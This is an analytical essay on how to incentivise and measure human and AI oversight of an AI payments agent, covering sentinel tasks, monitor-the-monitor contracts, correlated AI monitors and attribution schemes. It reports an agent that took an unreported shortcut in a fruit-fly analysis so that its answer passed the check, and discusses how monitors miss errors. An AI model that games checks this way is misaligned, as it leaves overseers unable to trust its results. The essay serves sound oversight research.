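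Another option is to pay reviewers for visible signs of checking. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), such a reward makes workers check AI output more, though the benefit varies with their abilities. But rewarding the payments reviewer for each invoice opened would not work, because the reviewer can open invoices without reading them.

### The residual claimant as monitor

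The company could instead hire someone to monitor the reviewer. Alchian and Demsetz saw that this monitor might shirk too, so they proposed making the monitor the residual claimant, the person who keeps the profit. The monitor would then lose money whenever a worker slacked, and wouldn't need supervision.

This works well for a small business whose owner is present. But the monitor also decides what to report about the workers and pays their wages. Suppose the head of payments keeps whatever remains of the department's budget, and the reviewer earns a bonus from that budget for a high catch rate. The head of payments then gains by reporting a low catch rate, which avoids paying the bonus.

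The economist David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring accurately. The contract works even when checking takes effort and only the monitor sees the result.

### Ann's till

Rahman's 2010 version of the article begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who is too busy to count the money in the till, so she hires Bob to compare it with the bills each night. If she pays Bob a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can collect it without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

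To solve this, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports that the till is correct. Bob doesn't know which kind of night it is until he counts the money.

The size of the payments matters, because if Ann took money on one night in ten and always paid the same wage, Bob could say "no mismatch" every night and get paid 90% of the time. Rahman's solution is to pay more for the rarer answer, illustrated with a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday 1, and monitoring costs Robinson 1. The owner usually tells Friday to work but sometimes tells him to shirk, and Robinson doesn't know which instruction Friday received.

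Suppose the owner tells Friday to work 90% of the time and, independently, asks Robinson to monitor 10% of the time. The payments on the days when Robinson has to monitor are:

| | Owner told Friday to work | Owner told Friday to shirk |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson reports that Friday worked | Robinson 1.11, Friday 10 | Nothing |
| Robinson reports that Friday shirked | Nothing | Robinson 10, Friday 0 |

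On other days, neither gets anything. Friday's payment of 10 comes on one day in ten, so it averages 1 and just covers his effort. Robinson's two payments are 1 / 0.9 and 1 / 0.1, which make every guess equally good:

| What Robinson does | Effort saved | Average payment | Total | Total if payments are 50% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports the truth | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rests and reports that Friday worked | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
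| Rests and reports that Friday shirked | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

With the original payments, Robinson is indifferent between monitoring and guessing. Any increase makes monitoring the better choice, since a monitor who looks collects both payments and a guesser collects only one. The tests reduce output, because Friday produces nothing on the days when he shirks on instruction. Making the tests rarer saves output but requires larger payments. If the owner told Friday to shirk only 1% of the time, Robinson would need a payment of 100 for correctly reporting it.

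### Where the regress ends

If Robinson monitors Friday and the owner tests Robinson, someone might still have to check for subtler kinds of shirking that the tests miss. Rahman argues that this chain comes to an end:

1. Suppose Robinson finds an easier way to monitor. If it changes the pattern of his reports after any instruction to Friday, the owner can detect the change and set payments that discourage it.
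2. If it never changes the pattern, the easier method distinguishes work from shirking exactly as well as the original one. The owner can let Robinson use it.
3. Robinson might find an even easier method, and the same argument applies again.
4. If Robinson has only a finite number of methods, he eventually reaches one that he can't improve on without the owner noticing.

The owner therefore has to deter only the shortcuts that make monitoring worse. This assumes the owner keeps the promise to pay, which is not guaranteed when the money is the owner's own. Rahman shows that with a second worker, the payments can go between Robinson and the workers. The owner then neither gains nor loses by reporting the results honestly.

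Collusion is a more serious weakness. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, Robinson can give the right answer without looking. Rahman gives a payment scheme that discourages Friday from volunteering this information, but with only one worker the scheme can't stop Robinson from buying the information. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) find that when a monitor can take bribes, an employer can benefit from randomly and secretly varying the monitor's incentives, because a worker who doesn't know what the monitor stands to lose doesn't know how large a bribe to offer. Whether this is the best policy depends on what each side already knows.

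### Sentinel tasks

Organisations already use tests like Ann's. Rahman mentions airport screening machines that show false images of bombs, shops that hire mystery shoppers, and employers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who include some images whose quality they already know. Yin and colleagues apply the idea to people who check AI, mixing tasks that contain a planted or known AI error into their normal work. They call these sentinel tasks.

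Let *ρ* be the share of tasks that are sentinels and *b* the bonus for correcting one. The reviewer knows both figures but not which tasks are sentinels. The average gain per task is now:

*ρbe* − *e*²/2

The reviewer does best by choosing *e* = *ρb*. The agent's error rate, *p*, doesn't affect this choice, because the reviewer earns the bonus by catching errors that the company planted. With 5% sentinels and a bonus of 10, the catch rate is 0.05 × 10 = 50%, whether the agent errs on 2% of payments or 0.002%. The average bonus cost is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task.

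If the reviewer still handled 10,000 drafts a month, 500 of them would be sentinels. The sentinels also measure the catch rate, and the last column shows the 95% margin of error for a month's estimate.

| Share of sentinels | Bonus | Catch rate | Average cost per task | Accuracy of the measured catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 50% | 0.25 | Within about 4 points |
| 5% | 16 | 80% | 0.64 | Within about 4 points |
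| 1% | 50 | 50% | 0.25 | Within about 10 points |

Using fewer sentinels doesn't increase the cost of bonuses, but it makes the measurement less accurate and the reviewer's income less predictable. The alternative is to estimate the catch rate from the agent's real errors. At an error rate of 0.2%, the agent would make only 20 errors a month, so the estimate could be off by 22 percentage points even if every missed error were later discovered.

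Checking 500 sentinels also takes 5% of the reviewer's 160 hours a month, or one working day, and leaves time for only 9,500 real payments.

### Tests that reviewers recognise and errors that escape

A reviewer who can recognise the sentinels will check only those. Yin and colleagues show that the catch rate depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is that an ordinary task is a sentinel. The rate falls from 50% to 40% if that belief is 20% below the true share, and to zero if the reviewer can always tell which tasks are sentinels.

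The company might not notice, because it measures the catch rate on the sentinels. Suppose the reviewer recognises half of the sentinels at a glance, perhaps because the fake account numbers all end in zeros. The reviewer corrects all of those. Only about 2.6% of the remaining drafts are sentinels, so the reviewer catches 26% of the errors in those drafts. The company measures a catch rate of 63%, but the rate for real errors is 26%.

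Past errors that somebody later corrected are the hardest sentinels to recognise, since the agent really made them. But an accurate agent produces few of these, and a reviewer may remember them. The company can also plant as many errors as it needs in correct drafts, but making them realistic takes work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted errors in scientific papers, and the first set was so basic that AI models caught them at once. Some of the better ones came from deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how the study calculated its main measure.

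Planted errors also measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out. The payments reviewer who catches 90% of wrong amounts and 10% of old account numbers would score 90% if the company planted only wrong amounts. Real errors are split evenly between the two kinds, so the reviewer's true catch rate is 50%. The company should plant errors in the same proportions as real errors and report the catch rate for each kind separately.

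Some sentinels could do damage if reviewers approved them. A reviewer with a 50% catch rate would approve 250 of the 500 planted errors, more than the 100 wrong payments the company was worried about, so the payment system has to block every sentinel after approval. If the block failed on 1% of the approved sentinels, two or three a month would send money to the wrong account. Those payments would be entirely the company's fault, and the records would have to show this. The company would also have to leave planted errors out of the agent's error rate, especially if the provider's fee depends on that rate.

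A bonus for caught errors can also produce false alarms, because a reviewer who sends back every draft as doubtful will send back all the sentinels too. Requiring the reviewer to give the correct account number to earn the bonus would help, as would a penalty for stopping correct payments. Ann's contract already discourages false alarms, because Bob loses his wage if he reports a mismatch on an ordinary night.

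### Whether reviewers accept the tests

Covert tests can make people feel that their employer is trying to trap them. One of Rahman's examples is a police department that dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. Yin and colleagues advise employers to pay fairly, make their policies transparent and respect reviewers' autonomy.

The company can announce the share of sentinels, the size of the bonus and how it will use the results without weakening the test, because the bonus works only if reviewers know about it. It can also identify each sentinel afterwards, so that reviewers learn what they missed and don't think the agent is less reliable than it is. Dismissing reviewers for missing sentinels, however, would give them a reason to share what they know about the tests, which is the collusion that Rahman's contract can't easily prevent.

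### Whether the bonus changes what people do

Yin and colleagues tested their payment scheme only on simulated reviewers, who responded to money as the model predicts. In one test, the reviewers put in only 25% to 75% of the expected effort. The scheme still estimated public opinion from survey data better than the alternatives did, but at that level of effort, a bonus designed to produce a 50% catch rate would produce a rate between 12.5% and 37.5%.

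Real people have responded less predictably. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, paid 180 people to identify distorted images with advice from an AI. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they answered without accepting the AI's advice. A third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence for doing so when the AI's confidence was low.

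| Payment | Accepted the AI's advice | Answered "independently" but matched the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly changed how often people accepted advice, but hardly changed how often they were right. Some of the matching answers were probably honest agreement, since the AI was often correct. But participants also wrote that they chose to answer independently just to get the bonus. The targeted bonus did raise accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people usually do better than the AI. A sentinel bonus would be harder to exploit by copying the AI's answer, because that answer is always wrong on a sentinel.

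Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) had people check facts in AI-written sentences and offered them a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Average accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences an AI fact-checker had got wrong, people without AI help improved from 61.4% to 67.1%. But the bonus didn't reduce over-reliance among people who could see the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The target may have seemed out of reach to someone who usually gets two thirds right. A sentinel bonus avoids that problem because it pays for each error caught.

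Evidence on rare targets is also mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the low-prevalence effect. Sentinels should help differently, by making errors more common. In the payments case, they would raise the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 7%. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, six of which did not improve the detection of rare targets. Inserting short periods with many targets and telling people how they did improved detection, but also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not help readers detect more cancers than having two people read each scan.

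Money also can't give the reviewer more time. Suppose the doubled caseload doubles the burden of effort *e* from *e*²/2 to *e*². The bonus that used to produce a 50% catch rate would now produce 25%. A low score on the sentinels therefore doesn't show that the reviewer was lazy. To measure the caseload's effect, the company could give the reviewer 500 sentinels in a month with the old caseload and 500 in a month with the new one. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, the measured drop would be accurate to within about 6 points. The manager would then be responsible for the drop, unless something else had changed between the two months.

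### When the monitor is another AI

The company could also use a second AI system to check the agent's drafts. Suppose it flags 500 of the 10,000, including 180 of the 200 wrong ones, and the reviewer reads only those. The reviewer now has 19 minutes for each draft, and 36% of them are wrong. A reward of about 1.4 for each correct result would be enough for a 50% catch rate. The same catch rate on the other 9,500 drafts, which contain 20 errors, would require a reward of nearly 240.

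This arrangement focuses the reviewer's attention where it is most useful, as Wharton recommends, but someone still has to answer for the 20 errors in drafts that nobody reads. The monitor can't, for the same reasons the agent can't. The head of payments is responsible for choosing to release unflagged drafts without review, and the monitor's provider is responsible for what it claimed about the system's accuracy. The reviewer is responsible only for the flagged drafts. If the company still puts the reviewer's name on all 10,000 approvals, the reviewer is again in the moral crumple zone.

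The monitor is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. A second copy of the same model may misread an invoice in the same way and miss the error in the draft. Shared mistakes between the monitor and the reviewer matter too. If both read every draft and each misses half of the 200 errors, 50 will get past both when their misses are independent, but 100 will when they miss the same ones.

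Some encouraging evidence suggests that different reviewers, human or AI, can miss different errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found surprisingly little correlation between the errors that different language models caught, though it leaves open whether there are kinds of errors they all miss. Jain and colleagues found that people and their AI fact-checker had partly different weaknesses. The AI judged 87.7% of all sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human vote only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

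The payments company should test the monitor on the agent's real past errors, because planted errors could make the monitor look more accurate than it is. The company should also keep testing the reviewer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* warns that better automated checks reduce the benefit of human checking skill, so reviewers may have less reason to maintain it.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes testing the whole system by planting flaws in AI agents' work and measuring the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. It also proposes timing each flaw from the agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a correction. A sudden increase in flags can cause long delays even if the monitor is accurate. If an update made the payments monitor flag 2,000 drafts a month, the reviewer would have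 less than five minutes for each. The company would have to delay payments or release some flagged drafts unread, and the head of payments would make that choice and have to answer for it.

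## Judging whether attribution improves oversight

The head of payments could now receive error rates, catch rates, Shapley shares and sentinel scores every month. These numbers improve oversight only if they change what people do. Oversight works when someone detects a problem, has the power to act on it, and acts in time.

Suppose the doubled caseload adds 60 wrong payments a month. An attribution that leads the manager to restore the old caseload two months earlier than they would have without it prevents 120 wrong payments. Even an accurate attribution prevents none if the manager would have acted just as soon anyway, or never acts.

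### Five tests for an attribution scheme

This definition suggests five tests:

1. A party that does better should not get more blame.
2. The party named should be able to change the outcome.
3. The result should arrive before the next decision that depends on it.
4. The result should survive reasonable changes to the baseline and the causal assumptions.
5. The result should stay accurate once people and AI systems know that someone is scoring them.

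The company could apply them to two documents based on the same records. A counterfactual report lists possible changes and their effects. An agent that met its standard would prevent 50 wrong payments a month, returning to the old caseload would prevent 60, and both together would prevent 80. A Shapley statement divides those 80 between the parties and assigns 35 to the agent and 45 to the reviewer.

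| Test | Counterfactual report | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Better work brings no extra blame | Passes | Passes in the simple case, but can fail if the agent starts guessing |
| The party named can change the outcome | Passes if each change listed is one that somebody can make | Fails if the reviewer gets 45 for a caseload the manager set |
| The result arrives in time | Depends on how quickly errors surface | The same |
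| The result survives other assumptions | Passes for the monthly effect of the caseload, but not for single payments | Fails |
| The result stays accurate under scoring | Only if it relies on records the parties don't write | The same, and the parties can also dispute the division |

The counterfactual report passes the first test because it compares each party with a fixed alternative. If the agent changes its behaviour and the joint result improves, fewer wrong payments go out. The number that would go out with an agent that met its standard stays the same, so the gap between the two shrinks. Work on performance monotonicity showed that Shapley shares don't guarantee this.

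Both documents are still poor measures of how well one party works, because each party's figure also depends on the other. If the agent's error rate rose from 2% to 3%, the estimated benefit of better reviewing would rise from 60 to 90 wrong payments, even though the reviewer had done nothing differently. The catch rate and the caseload are a better basis for judging the reviewer.

The second test depends on how the analyst describes each change. "The reviewer catches 80%" is a result that the reviewer may be unable to achieve in 58 seconds per payment, whereas "the manager halves the caseload" is an action a particular person can take. The analyst also has to include joint changes, because a list of individual changes would miss payments that two reviewers could have stopped only by acting together.

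Timing is a problem for both documents because the company discovers many wrong payments only when suppliers complain. If most complaints arrive within six weeks, the company won't have reliable figures for October until mid-December, after the manager has set the caseload for November and December. Sentinel tasks avoid this delay because the company knows at once whether the reviewer caught the planted error.

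On the fourth test, the reviewer's Shapley share ranges from 0 to 75 and the agent's from 25 to 70, depending on which of the earlier baselines is used. The parties' ranking also changes, so the company can't use the shares alone to decide which party to deal with first. The estimate for the old caseload is firmer because it compares two workloads that the company has actually used. It could still be wrong if something else lowered the catch rate, but the company can check by restoring the old caseload for a month. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) similarly argues that anyone who blames an AI agent's failure on its history should run the alternative.

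The fifth test is hard for any scheme that affects pay. A Shapley share adds another way to game the scheme, because each party can gain by arguing for a different baseline without preventing any errors. To check for gaming, the company can set aside some sentinels of a kind reviewers haven't seen before and exclude them from bonus calculations. If the catch rate rises on the familiar sentinels but not on the new ones, the score is becoming less useful.

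The counterfactual report is better for deciding what to fix, but the company still needs shares of responsibility when it has to divide a fixed sum, such as a loss or a bonus pool.

### Evidence from repairing and training agents

The clearest evidence that attribution helps comes from software. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find the step that made a run fail. They used more than 2,000 failed runs, labelling some by replay and making others by inserting errors.

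They then gave the model's diagnoses to three systems of AI agents working on general research questions, coding and mathematics. For three rounds, each system could use the diagnosis in its next attempt. Performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. The comparison methods, Self-Refine and CRITIC, had GPT-4.1 criticise the failed run instead. CRITIC made the agents worse, and in one case accuracy was 5.5% lower by the third round.

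These gains are surprising given how often the diagnosis was wrong. Without access to the correct answer, the model identified the right step in only 21% of the long runs and 37% of the short runs in Who&When. The agents also received the model's reasoning, so they may have benefited from sensible general advice even when the model identified the wrong step. An experiment that deliberately gave some agents the wrong step would show how much the attribution itself contributed.

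Scores for individual steps can also help choose between attempts. Oh and colleagues score steps by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning. They had agents attempt each task eight times and kept the attempt with the best score. This worked better than using the model's confidence or separate models trained to judge the steps.

Li and colleagues used counterfactual Shapley credit to train agents. In one test, the agent's first move leads to one of two branches. Its last move decides the reward on the first branch, and a coin toss decides it on the second. A good method should give the last move no credit on the coin-toss branch and give the first move more credit for leading to the branch where skill matters. Of the methods they tested, only theirs did both. In three small simulated environments, agents trained with nine earlier methods took much longer to learn the hard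 tasks than agents trained with theirs, or never learned them.

Training on this credit also provably doesn't change which behaviour is best. But the proof applies to one agent dividing credit among its own moves, not to a provider and a reviewer who each want a smaller share of the blame.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose dividing credit among a team of agents by Shapley value when the team succeeds, and assigning blame by locating the first error when it fails. They point out that penalising every step after the first error would also penalise agents that tried to repair it. Their proposal is theoretical, and they leave experiments to future work.

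All of this work aims to make software perform better. Nobody in these experiments had to notice a problem among thousands of routine cases or persuade a manager to spend money on it. The agents also had no reason to dispute a diagnosis, but a reviewer who could lose a bonus would have one. Repairing an agent may even make human oversight harder, since rarer errors are easier to miss.

### When a reviewer makes a flawed system acceptable

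Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argued that people are unable to perform the required oversight. Such policies can therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm or deciding not to use it. Workload is part of the problem. Green says in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

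Suppose the payments company is considering replacing clerks who get 3% of payments wrong with a worse agent that gets 10% wrong. If a reviewer caught half of the agent's errors, 500 wrong payments would go out each month instead of 300. The agent would be an improvement only if the reviewer caught more than 70% of its errors. If the company adopts the agent because "a human checks everything", the reviewer's presence has led to 200 more wrong payments a month.

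A precise attribution could mislead the company in the same way. A monthly chart dividing the 500 wrong payments between the agent and the reviewer would look like careful management, but it wouldn't show that the clerks did better.

A defender of human oversight could reply that an imperfect check still prevents harm. The company's current agent has a 2% error rate, so using it without a reviewer would already be better than going back to the clerks, and the reviewer stops another 100 wrong payments a month. Green's objection therefore depends on whether the organisation would have used the system without the reviewer. It is strongest when the system is acceptable only with an effective reviewer and nobody has measured how effective the reviewer is.

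### What it takes to oversee an agent

Reviewers may struggle even when they have enough time. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They also interviewed people who build, use and study agents.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

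An attribution scheme that starts from losses would miss a shortcut like this, just as high success rates hid the skipped checks under Malenfant's optimised prompts. The payments agent was copying last month's account numbers, and neither the counterfactual report nor the Shapley statement would show this until some of the numbers were wrong.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it, and timely intervention. In the systems they observed, builders tended to provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, without giving users enough information to know when to use them. Just giving users more information can also fail. They cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take half an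 hour to read at 240 words a minute.

A reliable attribution could reduce the work of oversight. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, a form of attribution that doesn't assign anyone a share of responsibility. They also want organisations that deploy agents to give overseers time, training and the authority to stop the agents.

Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory, and they did not measure whether any method of oversight worked better than another. The fruit-fly case could also count as a success for human review, since the scientists found the shortcut. They were experts deliberately testing the agent, which is very different from approving a payment every 58 seconds. But a company could review a sample of drafts in the same way. If the payments agent took a recognisable shortcut on one draft in ten, carefully checking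 how it prepared 50 random drafts would be more than 99% likely to reveal it.

### Where people improve on the AI

People sometimes make the decisions worse. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this by asking 2,000 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, while the AI, GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true without web access. Every participant worked under several arrangements and earned more for accurate answers.

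An August 2026 revision also predicts how some of the arrangements would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access. The prediction assumes people would respond to Sol's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

| Who decides | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Predicted accuracy with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | Not applicable |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 83.0% |
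| The AI | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| The AI when it is confident, and otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 86.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, and otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | Not given |

The AI alone was slightly more accurate than people who saw its estimates and decided every case. In an earlier stage with 1,501 other participants, the two were about equally accurate. Letting the AI decide when it was confident and leaving the rest to people was more accurate than either, so the experiment doesn't support removing people entirely. With Sol, though, people would decide about 14% of the statements and add less than half a percentage point to overall accuracy.

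People went wrong mainly by trusting their own judgement too much. In the first stage, 16% of the statements they rated as definitely true were false. After every statement, participants saw their own answer, the AI's estimate and the correct answer, so they learned immediately whether they or the AI had been right. Their accuracy still hardly improved during the session, which is discouraging for attribution. Since everyone got this feedback, the experiment can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

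People may contribute more when they have information the AI lacks. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists performed better when they received contextual information that the AI didn't have. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave those predictions too little weight. Moehring told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that one solution is to train people to combine the two kinds of information better, and another is to train AI systems to focus on information that people aren't already using.

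The payments reviewer has a similar advantage when a supplier can confirm a new account number by phone. The reviewer might also prevent one very large loss, which would count the same as a small one in a simple accuracy score. Even if the agent pays most invoices alone, the head of payments still has to decide which invoices it can handle that way and notice when that decision no longer makes sense. The fact-checking experiment did not test that kind of oversight.

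### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave an attribution to some human overseers, withheld it from others, and measured which group dealt with more problems, though such a study may exist. In one of the closest experiments, *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with an AI whose intermediate steps they could see. They averaged 66% accuracy across all conditions, compared with 70% for the AI. The experiment tested whether people relied on the AI appropriately, not whether they could correct a system that kept failing.

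*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) has a more useful design. Some participants worked with an AI, and others worked with the same AI but also received a description of how it behaved on particular kinds of cases. An experiment on attribution could compare groups in the same way, but the extra information would have to cover the people and their working conditions as well as the AI.

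The payments provider could run a randomized trial if it had enough customers, assigning their payments departments to three groups. Every department would receive its error rate and catch rate each month, so that the benefit of keeping records isn't mistaken for a benefit of attribution. The second group would also receive a counterfactual report, and the third would also receive Shapley shares. Researchers would count the wrong payments and measure how long each department took to reverse a harmful change, such as a doubled caseload.

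Suppose departments of similar size average 100 wrong payments a month, with a standard deviation of 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 20, the provider would need about 35 departments in each group. A single company with one reviewer could not run this experiment. The provider would benefit from results that made its agent look good, so independent researchers should choose the measures before the experiment starts.
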